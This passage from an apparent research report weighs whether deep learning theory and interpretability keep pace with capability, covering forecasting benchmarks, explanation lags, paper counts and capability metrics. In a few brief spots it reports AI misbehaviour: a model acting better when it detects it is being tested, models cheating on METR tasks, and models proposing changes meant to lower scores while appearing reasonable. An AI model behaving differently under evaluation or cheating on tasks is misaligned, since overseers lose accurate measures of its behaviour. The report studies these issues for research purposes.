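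Anthropic could reach that diagnostic goal while most of a model's computation remained unexplained, just as a doctor can find a tumor without knowing how it formed. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still wrote that methods for explaining models lagged behind the models' capabilities, and warned that the gap could widen as models grow. Neither they nor Amodei quantified the gap.

### Full explanations or useful tools

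Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineered the addition network, now leads a team that has given up on doing the same for large models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away, and larger ones keep revealing concepts absent from smaller ones. When researchers delete one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the deleted part look unimportant. Current models also reason at length and use outside tools, so explaining how they choose a single token covers less of what they do.

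The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and reduced their errors, but it couldn't tell how a given error affected their usefulness. It learned more by testing them on tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from their features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. It now tries the simplest method first and judges it by results. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarized the more modest hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques covering the rest.

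The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehavior had fallen to 0%, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. Anthropic researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They got the best pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without using a sparse autoencoder and while knowing very little about how the rest of the model worked. The intervention was useful, but it shows that a successful intervention can be weak evidence that researchers understand the model.

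Gao, by contrast, argues that some hypotheses predict the same behavior and can be told apart only by looking inside the model. Gao also expects full explanations to hold up better as models change, because someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, but sees this as room for measurable progress, starting with a fully interpretable version of GPT-1. A commenter on Gao's post replied that the goal is probably unattainable, because being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it, and no one can keep track of that much detail.

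ARC's researchers had complete access to 432 weights and still got stuck. Their experience suggests that *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page from Stanford, is too optimistic in arguing that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a better argument for ambition when it objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Google DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should keep pursuing full explanations, but wants to judge that work by what it achieves on practical tasks. Gao would judge it by stricter tests of the explanations themselves. Those tests are more useful for tracking the gap between theory and practice, because a tool can improve without anyone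 understanding the model better.

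## Forecasting tests of whether experimental results can be predicted

Understanding can also be tested without examining a network's internals, because researchers who know how training works should be able to predict an experiment's result. Simon and colleagues apply this standard to their proposed theory and want experiments to confirm every major development in it. Researchers can already use scaling laws to forecast a larger model's loss from small runs, but engineers more often want to know whether a particular change will help. Since 2025, several groups have measured how well people and language models can predict this. The best language models now do better than experts on some of these tests, but theory may contribute little to their success.

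### Which of two ideas works better

For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The forecaster reads a description of each idea and predicts which one did better on more benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea came out after June 1, 2024, the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model they mainly used.

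Wen and colleagues asked 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs on language-model topics such as reasoning and alignment. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the figure to 60.0%, but this overstates the experts' accuracy because Wen and colleagues used the answers to identify the best ones. A version of GPT-4.1 that had trained on 6,000 older pairs and could search earlier papers was right on 64.4% of the same pairs and 77% of the full test set.

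The lead over the experts is 29 correct pairs to 22. With only 45 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about seven percentage points, so the size of the lead is very uncertain. The pairs were also chosen to be challenging, and researchers don't usually decide what to work on after nine minutes with a summary. Still, the experts showed no sign of being able to predict the results that quickly.

Each model answered every question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and got no credit if its answers disagreed. Tossing a coin for each answer would therefore score 25%. Models without the special training scored around 50%, so they may have had some skill, although Wen and colleagues describe that score as no better than guessing.

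The system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, which suggests it wasn't simply picking the newer idea, even though new methods usually beat older ones in published comparisons. It was also right on 21 of 33 pairs from unpublished projects (63.6%), which is encouraging but could still be luck.

### How much an idea will change the score

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked language models to predict an experiment's score rather than just pick a winner. They started from working programs for eight old competitions on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Three language models proposed 288 ideas for changing the programs, half meant to improve the score and half meant to lower it while still looking reasonable, and then implemented them. Five models were given the program, its score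 and the proposed idea, and predicted the new score. After Bansal and colleagues removed failed runs and unusable predictions, 269 ideas remained. They divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that task, so that they could combine tasks scored in different units, such as dollars of taxi fare and percentages.

| Forecaster | R² | Right direction | Share of best idea's gain | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
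|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

R², the share of the variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, was about one half for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model correctly predicted whether the score would improve or decline for 82% of the ideas. About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting a decline would have been right at most 57% of the time.

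The fourth column converts R² into a more practical measure, how much an engineer would gain by running only the idea with the highest forecast. If the effects of 20 ideas follow a bell curve, the best idea will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is r, the idea with the highest forecast will on average be r × 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation r is the square root of R², and for Opus 5.5 it is 0.7. Running only the idea it forecasts to do best would therefore yield about 1.31 standard deviations, or 70% of the gain from running all 20 and keeping the best.

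The real figure is probably lower. Most of the measured effects were close to zero and a few were very large, so they didn't follow a bell curve. An engineer also chooses among ideas that all seem likely to help, which are harder to tell apart than ideas in a mixture that includes deliberately bad ones. Accuracy also varied a lot by task, with Opus 5.5 reaching an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

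Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When a score actually rose by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. Even a sensible forecaster should underestimate the largest changes, because they are partly due to luck that can't be foreseen. If predictions are right on average, the figure in the fifth column should equal R², but for Opus 5.5 it is 0.61 and R² is 0.49. Dividing R² by the fifth-column figure gives the last column, the average actual change per unit of predicted change. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1, the actual change averaged 0.8, so someone using these forecasts should shrink them slightly.

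### Choosing what to try next

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested forecasting less directly, by measuring how well a researcher chooses experiments and learns from their results. Each of its eight secret tasks resembled work at an AI laboratory, such as selecting pretraining data. The researcher, a person or a language model, could only describe experiments. A separate AI system wrote the code and ran them, using up to 40 hours on one processor. *TasteVal* compared 20 models with 24 human experts, using the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

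Their main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how long the model and the expert took to reach the same score. If a model needs 20 hours to match what took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and results differed greatly between them.

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before that. Their final scores, measured from a weak starting solution and relative to the expert's result, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the relative final score rose from 0.70 to 1.14.

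Both trends come from the same runs. Scores usually improve slowly toward the end of a run, so a researcher who gets slightly better results can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. The first measure is more relevant to how much computing time a laboratory could save, and the second to how much better its models would be. Neither measures understanding directly, and anyone comparing understanding with capability could find a fast or a slow trend depending on which measure they chose.

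The way the models worked is another reason for caution. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The strongest submissions mostly combined known methods. The human submissions contained nothing new either, but the best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

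### How much was predictable

Two runs of the same program can end with different scores because they start from different random weights or see the data in a different order. This variation limits any forecaster, since even a perfect theory of training might predict the average score exactly and still get each run's score wrong.

Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this limit in a side experiment. They gave models the history of a research run and asked them to predict the score of the next experiment, 1,173 times. They measured errors relative to how much scores had been changing in that run. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.608. They then ran 24 of the experiments nine times each and found that even someone who knew each experiment's true average score would have an error of 0.211. The best models had closed about half the gap between these two errors, which puts their own error near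 0.41. If progress continues at its rate since 2024, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

Economists have a name for this fraction. *Completeness*, as *Theory as data compression* (2026) defines it, is

(baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) applied the measure to theories of human behavior. A leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete despite large errors, because nearly all of the remaining error was noise. The best of the tested models of how people make up random sequences was only 24% complete. Without an estimate of the noise, these two cases would be hard to distinguish. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so the half of the variation that Opus 5.5 missed could be mostly noise or mostly variation that a better forecaster could predict. Even Jaffe and Sherburn's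 limit is probably too low, because they didn't measure the variation from programming the same idea in different ways. If so, the models are closer to the true limit than they appear.

### Prediction without theory

A forecaster can be accurate without knowing why things happen. Kepler could predict planets' orbits from their shapes, but Newton's law of gravity also explained the shapes and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that matched its answers. The formulas were nonsensical, and each of five samples of solar systems led to a different one.

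In response to the claim that transformers can't learn Newton's law, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that they can if they have a few simple inductive biases. For example, a transformer given only the most recent positions tends to work with forces, while one given a long history tends to fit the shape of the orbit. This also strengthens the case against judging a model's understanding by its accuracy, since two networks can predict the same orbits in different ways.

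Wen and colleagues' system raises the same doubt. GPT-4.1 reached 77% accuracy when they trained it only on which idea had won. When they instead trained it on its own written arguments that had led to the right answer, it reached 48%, so it did not learn from its explanations what it had learned from the results. They call the system a black box and can't rule out that it relies on superficial clues. They tested 289 possible clues, such as a preference for more specialized ideas. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when a clue favored the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. Such clues may help, but they don't seem to account for all of its skill.

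Two of Bansal and colleagues' examples show that an accurate forecast can have little to do with learning theory. In one task, the program had to predict which people asking for a free pizza on the website Reddit would get one. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that showed whether the giver's username was known, which nearly reveals the answer. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. In the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed increasing the penalty on large weights tenfold in the first stage of training, which is much closer to what theorists study. Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29, but the score rose by 1.00. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but a single accuracy figure would count both kinds of forecast equally.

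In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on the role of memory. They asked Claude Opus 5 to rank proposed changes to AI systems, with and without records of earlier experiments on the same system. Across five systems, the records raised the average rank correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. Simply averaging the results of the most similar past experiments beat Opus 5 without records on four of the five systems. For changes to one small language model, all 13 forecasting models tested did better with records, and the weakest with records beat the strongest without them. More thinking time helped much less than records did. Much of forecasting skill therefore seems to come from knowing the results of earlier experiments.

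Memory doesn't explain everything, however. When the records came from other systems, the crude method's average correlation was only 0.36, while Opus 5 averaged 0.63 without records and 0.73 with them. In one case, the crude method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would help a model called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036 bits per byte. Opus 5 had predicted, without seeing any records, that it would be worse by 0.035.

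Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They showed forecasters the first fifth of each of 682 training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On smooth loss curves, the best language model did only slightly better than a curve-fitting program given no information about the experiment, scoring 0.66 against 0.62. In a separate test, runs differed by a code change that took effect only after the visible part, so extrapolation was useless. Two language models, given a description of the change, put all 36 pairs of runs in the right order, so they clearly had some knowledge of how training works. But the rankings don't reveal whether that knowledge came from theory or from thousands of reports of similar changes, and no method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

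### A test that would isolate theory

Researchers could test what theory contributes by asking the same forecasters to predict the same experiments with and without a theoretical result. Wang and colleagues' experiment comes close, but they added a set of past results instead of a theoretical one. Because a theory paper usually contains past results too, the comparison group should get the paper's experiments without its theory, so that any remaining difference comes from the theory.

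Suppose the forecasters' average error is 0.41 without the theory and 0.36 with it, and repeated runs show that noise accounts for 0.21. The theory has then removed 0.05 of the 0.20 of removable error, or a quarter. Repeating the test every year with the latest theoretical results and a new sample of experiments would show whether this fraction was growing.

Language models are convenient forecasters because starting a new conversation erases their memory of the first attempt. But a model whose training data covered a theory can't be used in the group that forecasts without it, so the results must be newer than the training data. The forecaster should also stay the same from year to year, since otherwise a better model could be mistaken for better theory. An open-weight model would work because anyone can store it, but it would gradually become outdated. The training data of a 2026 model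 won't include the optimizers of 2029, so both groups would need a description of any new method.

The experiments should come from what engineers are actually trying, because theorists would naturally pick cases that suit their theories. Simon and colleagues want theorists to be explicit about what a theory can't describe, and the test could enforce this by requiring them to declare in advance which experiments their result covers. A result that halves the error on 2% of experiments narrows the gap much less than one that cuts the error by a tenth on all of them.

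Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, show why the comparison group is necessary. Their AI system read research papers and wrote theories, which they checked against papers from the following six months. Where there was relevant evidence, it supported 90% of the predictions from theories written to be accurate and 61% of those from theories written to be novel. The first group may have scored higher partly because many of its predictions were things any researcher would have expected. Scoring a theory by how much it improves a forecast would remove that advantage. Later papers also tested only 16% of the laws written to be novel, compared with 51% of those written to be accurate, so the organizers of a yearly test would have to run some experiments themselves.

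If a theory changes the forecasters' answer on one pair of ideas in five and raises their accuracy by five percentage points, the test would need about 600 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That is 13 times as many as Wen and colleagues gave their experts. Language models could judge 600 pairs cheaply, but people should judge at least some of them, because a theorem that improved only the models' forecasts might help engineering without improving researchers' understanding.

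## Publication records, time lags and expert judgement

A yearly forecasting test would take several years to show a trend, but the historical record already covers more than a decade. Researchers can use it to measure how long each new phenomenon took to explain, to count theory papers, or to compare what experts have said about progress. None of these methods gives a reliable trend yet, mostly because each depends on someone's judgement of what counts as an explanation, a theory paper or progress.

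### How long phenomena stay unexplained

The table covers nine well-known phenomena. Many of the dates come from Simon and colleagues, but the choice of cases and the judgments about what is explained are this report's own. The lag runs from discovery to the first explanation that held up in tests, or to 2026 if no explanation is settled.

| Phenomenon | Discovery | First explanation that survived testing | Lag in years | Still unexplained |
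|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's advantage over stochastic gradient descent | 2014 | None settled | 12+ | Why it wins on language models |
| Batch normalization | 2015 | None settled; the inventors' explanation failed a test | 11+ | Why it helps so many networks |
| Doubling the learning rate with the batch size | 2017 | 2017, training as a continuous random process | 0 | How small-batch noise affects what a network learns |
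| Scaling laws | 2017 | Partial, 2026: one exponent for two collections of text | 9+ | Exponents of large models |
| Double descent | 2018 (seen by 1989) | 2020 or earlier, in linear models | 2 | How far the explanation carries over to deep networks |
| In-context learning | 2020 | Partial, 2022: circuits that continue repeated text | 6+ | How models pick up less repetitive tasks |
| Neural collapse | 2020 | 2021, the arrangement minimizes the loss | 1 | Why classes separate so regularly from layer to layer |
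| Edge of stability | 2021 (early sign in 2018) | 2022, self-stabilization | 1 | Why sharpness rises in the first place |
| Grokking | 2021 | 2023, for addition with remainders | 2 | When the sudden improvement will come |

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In neural collapse, the last hidden layer of an image classifier maps all the pictures of one class to nearly the same point by the end of training, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. A year after this pattern was reported, theorists showed that it gives the lowest possible loss when training uses cross-entropy and a little weight decay.

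The average time lag is misleading because four of the nine phenomena are still unexplained. The other five took an average of 1.2 years to explain. Including the four unexplained ones at their present ages raises the average to 4.9 years, and it will keep rising until somebody explains them. The median is safer because it stays at two years however long the open cases last.

The same problem can create a false trend. The long lags all belong to phenomena discovered by 2020, but one discovered in 2021 can't have a lag of more than five years yet. It is fairer to compare how many phenomena were explained within two years of discovery, which was one of the four discovered before 2018 and four of the five discovered since. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because if the five quick explanations were assigned at random among the nine phenomena, the later group would do at least this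 well one time in six.

Whether a phenomenon counts as explained is also a judgment, and the result depends heavily on it. The accepted explanation of double descent is for linear models, and the one for grokking comes from a tiny network that does arithmetic. If an explanation has to work for the kinds of network people use, both remain unexplained. The median lag then rises from two years to at least six, and the later group's lead shrinks to two out of five, against one out of four for the earlier group. The start dates are also debatable. Double descent took two years to explain counting from when it was named, and about 31 counting from the earliest known observation.

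Where a phenomenon came from may be the most informative difference between the cases explained quickly and the unsettled ones. Researchers studying how networks learn discovered double descent, neural collapse, the edge of stability and grokking, usually in small, clean experiments, and explained all four quickly by the looser standard. The four unsettled cases came from people trying to build better models or plan larger ones. The learning-rate rule is the only case from engineering that theorists explained quickly. Nine hand-picked cases can't prove much, but they suggest that theorists are fastest with puzzles they isolated themselves, as we would expect from LeCun's remark about the street light.

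### Counting theory papers

The number of theory papers has almost certainly grown, because the leading machine learning conferences have grown so much. According to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), NeurIPS published 412 papers in 2014 and 4,036 in 2024, while ICLR went from 69 to 2,261. The number of theory papers at NeurIPS would have had to grow about tenfold over that decade to keep the same share. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 9,467 submissions to NeurIPS in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025.

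Theory's share of deep learning papers has probably fallen. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks topics at five conferences and finds that language models rose from almost nothing to overtake reinforcement learning at NeurIPS by 2025. Established topics such as optimization and generalization still produced many papers there, but their share fell. This is only indirect evidence about theory, since many optimization papers contain none.

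The website tally *ai cv top conference paper distribution* (2026) sorts accepted papers from 2025 and 2026 by the subject area on the submission form. It lists 492 papers under "theory" and 329 under "learning theory". The first label appears to come from NeurIPS and the second from ICLR. If so, theory made up about 9.3% of accepted papers at NeurIPS in 2025, and learning theory about 3.6% at ICLR over the two years.

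The difference doesn't mean that NeurIPS is more than twice as theoretical. Its theory area also covers control theory and algorithmic game theory, according to the call for papers reproduced in MyHuiban's *Conference Information*. Common keywords under the NeurIPS label include online learning, which often has nothing to do with neural networks, whereas "deep learning theory" is among the most common under the ICLR label. Authors also choose their own labels. NeurIPS (2020) explained that subject areas help the organizers find suitable reviewers, so someone with a theorem about gradient descent may sensibly choose "optimization".

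Keywords are also a poor way to identify theory papers. González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, collected all 24,445 usable ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024 and used author-supplied keywords to sort them into 45 classes. They could label only 53.4% of the papers, and none of the classes is theory. The optimization class combines gradient descent with Bayesian optimization, a way of choosing which experiment to run next. They also found 366 papers (about 1.5%) with "understanding" in the title, but such a title may describe an aim more than a result.

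*ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) sorts papers by the kind of idea they contain rather than by subject, which is better suited to counting theory papers. Its category for papers that characterize a limit and then surpass it made up 5.7% of papers at ICML and 4.3% elsewhere. But these figures compare conferences rather than years, and many of the limits may not be theoretical.

A count of AI safety papers used a better method. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, using their titles and abstracts. It put each paper into one of four broad classes, then sorted the safety papers by topic. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Changes in the conferences' own labels could not have created this trend, because the same model classified every paper.

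Researchers could count theory papers the same way, with a few changes. The classifier should allow a paper to belong to several classes, since interpretability, the largest topic in the safety count, is also an attempt at understanding. It should also record whether a paper proves a guarantee, makes a quantitative prediction or proposes a mechanism, and whether anyone tested the result on a kind of network that people use. Determining whether there was such a test often requires the full text. Hugging Face hosts accepted ICML papers with their abstracts and the areas their authors chose, so researchers could compare the classifier's labels with those areas.

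People would also have to check a sample by hand, because even small error rates can distort the count when few papers are about deep learning theory. Suppose 4% of papers are, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will flag 5.5% of all papers, and more than a third of those will be mistakes. If the hand-checked sample gives both rates, the true share can be calculated as (5.5 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 4%. The sample should include papers from every period, since the way people write abstracts has changed. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that sensational words in NeurIPS abstracts rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. A classifier that relies on the claims in abstracts might mistake bolder claims for more theory.

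Even a perfect count of papers would measure effort rather than understanding. Five incompatible explanations of scaling laws add five papers, of which at most one can be wholly right, and a paper that settles a question may lead to fewer papers on it. Readers can also fall behind. Rangarajan and Krishnan report that NeurIPS grew about fiftyfold between 1987 and 2024, while its abstracts fell from about 24 to 13 on a standard 100-point scale of reading ease. The average paper cited about 11 others in 1987 and 61 in 2022. The evidence on readability is mixed, since ratings of the same abstracts by six language models showed no decline. Reading-ease formulas are mostly based on syllable counts and sentence lengths, so they don't measure how clear an abstract is to a specialist. But no researcher can read fifty times as many papers as in 1987, and a result that nobody reads adds little to the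 field's understanding.

### What researchers said in 2023 and 2025

Experts can weigh one important result against a hundred minor ones, which a count of papers can't do. In 2023, Goldblum and colleagues published interviews intended as the start of a regular survey, with new people in each edition, so that readers could follow how opinions change. One question was why there had been no progress towards understanding deep learning. Three of the six people who answered, Wilson, Cho and Nakkiran, rejected the premise.

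Cho pointed to vanishing gradients, a problem that researchers identified in the early 1990s. The signal that tells early layers how to change can shrink as it passes back through the network. If each of 50 layers passes on 80% of it, only about 0.001% reaches the first. This helps explain why shortcut connections, which carry signals past some of the layers, make deep networks trainable. Nakkiran argued that engineers with no understanding at all would have no idea what adding a single parameter might do, whereas real engineers have strong and useful intuitions. But alchemists also had useful intuitions, so having them meets only a low standard of understanding.

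The others were less hopeful, for different reasons. Alex Smola called understanding such flexible functions in general "mission impossible". Max Welling expected some progress but thought people might have to live with systems that reason in unfamiliar ways. He was content for them to be certified for particular uses, as airplane software is. Lipton questioned whether people had understood the older methods any better. Before deep learning, experts designed the features by hand, and theory covered only the simple model that used them. Nobody had a good theory of what makes a feature useful. Deep learning made feature design part of the algorithm, so some of the gap that seemed to open after 2012 already existed.

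Two years later, Matus Telgarsky, a theorist at New York University, listed seven open problems in a set of slides titled *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*. The first is Lipton's question of when gradient descent learns features. Telgarsky's example shows how little anyone had proved. The input is a row of 100 coins, and the label depends only on whether two particular coins match, so a network has to discover which of the 4,950 possible pairs matters. In 2024 Margalit Glasgow proved a result about how a two-layer network learns to do this. According to Telgarsky, the result breaks down if the network starts from the usual random weights, or if the label depends on three coins instead of two. For practical networks, including transformers, he lists as unknown when learned features reduce the number of examples needed.

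His second problem is what different architectures can and can't do. Theorists partly understand what a third layer adds to a plain two-layer network, but he saw no practically relevant understanding of deeper networks, and wrote that "current theory provides no practical guidance". Three more problems are speculative, such as finding a replacement for the transformer. The last two are about the research community, and one of them is what theory is for. He suggested that theorists can analyze existing methods, in which case they should "accept being left behind", pursue rigor and beautiful mathematics and enjoy being behind, or design new algorithms.

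### The case for a coming theory

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues made the most detailed argument that the field is on its way to a theory. They offered five lines of evidence, four of which this report has already covered: simplified networks that can be solved exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws such as scaling laws, and theories of hyperparameters such as μP. The fifth is that very different networks often end up alike. For example, two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more similar to those of vision models, although a 2026 study found that this depends heavily on the measure of similarity.

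The five lines support different conclusions. Solvable networks, limits and hyperparameter theories have produced predictions that experiments confirmed, so they are evidence that part of a theory exists. Empirical laws and similarities between networks are things a theory would have to explain. Their regularity suggests that an explanation might be simple, as Kepler's laws did before Newton, but it doesn't show that anyone is close to finding one. According to one such law, the weights in a trained network's first layer line up with the input directions to which the output is most sensitive. This law often works very well, but theorists can only partly explain it.

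The paper admits that theory plays little role in daily practice and describes the mysteries as "arguably deeper than they were one or two decades ago", because practice has moved on to language models and image generators. One can therefore be optimistic about theory even while the gap grows. The paper also lists ten open problems that its authors expect a theory to solve within a decade. Besides the questions about scaling exponents and optimizers, they include eliminating hyperparameters and precisely defining a network's features. These predictions can be checked, but their wording is loose enough that people may disagree in 2036 about whether a problem has been solved, so it would help to agree now on what would count as a solution.

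They answer five objections:

- **Decades of work haven't produced a theory.** Deep learning's success is recent, many more people now work on it, and major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop.
- **Theorists understand only primitive systems.** Partial theories are already useful for large models, as μP is for choosing learning rates.
- **Only a model's high-level behavior matters.** Behavior needs study too, much as psychology coexists with biology and physics.
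- **The missing theory is about data.** The field needs a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it.
- **AI will understand itself first.** Theory is useful now, AI is more likely to make the breakthroughs together with people than alone, and human oversight will need a theory that people can follow.

The answer on data is convincing, since what a network learns depends on both the data and the network. The first answer explains why there is no theory yet, but a field that was never going to find one could have given the same explanation. The last answer depends on a forecast about AI that looks less certain than the rest, given that language models already outperform experts at predicting some experiments, though its point about oversight doesn't depend on that forecast. Several of the fourteen authors know the subject unusually well but aren't neutral judges of it, because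 they did some of the work they cite as evidence, including Jacot's on the neural tangent kernel and Cohen's on the edge of stability.

### Lawrence Chan's objections

Lawrence Chan, who helped reverse-engineer the network that adds by rotating, liked the paper as an overview but was not persuaded by the claim in its title. He thought it made a better case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be useful or broad. In his view, learning mechanics had mostly explained things that people already knew. The clear exception was μP, and even that can be derived from a toy model or found by experiment.

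Chan's main complaint was that learning mechanics is not ambitious enough. Older learning theory was meant to explain why networks generalize. Learning mechanics is meant to describe the averages and overall course of training, not to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned. Chan argued that it could succeed completely and still fall short of being a theory of deep learning.

In a later exchange, Chan compared the field with what physicists knew about the sun before the Second World War. They knew what it was made of and where its energy came from, and they had statistical relationships between the mass, brightness and temperature of stars. Deep learning has something like those relationships in its scaling laws. But it has only a rudimentary account of how gradient descent on a large network produces a capable system, which would be the equivalent of knowing the sun's composition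 and energy source. Chan still wanted more investment in theory, but he thought any approach claiming to explain much of deep learning should either offer a clearly new insight or earn trust through interesting experimental results.

A few days later Chan partly changed his mind. He had thought of μP as the achievement of one exceptional researcher, Greg Yang. After reading more of the older papers, he saw that μP had grown out of at least two earlier lines of work, both called mean-field theory. One studied how signals travel through a deep network with random weights, before training. The other described how very wide two-layer networks change as they learn features. He concluded that at least one tradition in deep learning theory had built on its own results and made predictions that practice confirmed, and that he had given the field too little credit. He still considered it far from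 established that theory would explain why large networks generalize, why particular architectures work, or which features a network learns.

Chan had read more of the theory in those few days, but the theory itself hadn't changed. An expert's overall verdict can therefore change for reasons unrelated to progress. If a survey also interviews different people each time, as Goldblum and colleagues planned, its results will be even harder to read as a trend.

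Expert surveys would be more useful if they asked about particular phenomena. A fixed panel of researchers could read the same few papers on each phenomenon in the table, then say whether they accept the explanation and for which networks. If 20 of 50 researchers accepted an explanation of Adam's advantage one year and 35 of the same 50 accepted one three years later, that would be much better evidence of progress than a general feeling that the field is doing well. It would also replace one author's judgment about what is explained with a number others could check.

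## Comparing the growth of understanding with the growth of capability

Determining whether theory is catching up with practice requires measuring both how fast theory is advancing and how fast networks are improving. A panel of experts that agreed every year on which phenomena theorists had explained would measure only the progress in theory. Several groups now measure how fast networks are improving, but they use different units, and the choice of measure can determine whether the gap seems to be closing or widening.

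### Three measures of capability

The simplest measure of capability growth is training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, it doubles every 5.2 months. Compute is easy to compare over time because an arithmetic operation is the same unit in 2026 as in 2020. But it is an input to training, and a developer can use a lot of it to train a bad model.

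METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how difficult a task they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and pays professionals to attempt most of them, timing the successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

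METR's original paper found that the horizon was doubling every seven months, according to emptysqua.re's review, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's current fit gives a doubling time of about 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year at the first rate and about sevenfold at the second.

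The best models are becoming too capable for this test to measure reliably. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and cheating by models makes the readings even less reliable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got 11.3 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

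The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a comparable index of mathematics problems. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Because only the difference between θ and b matters, adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore has to fix the scale by convention, and gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first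 models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning have improved by 6 points a year.

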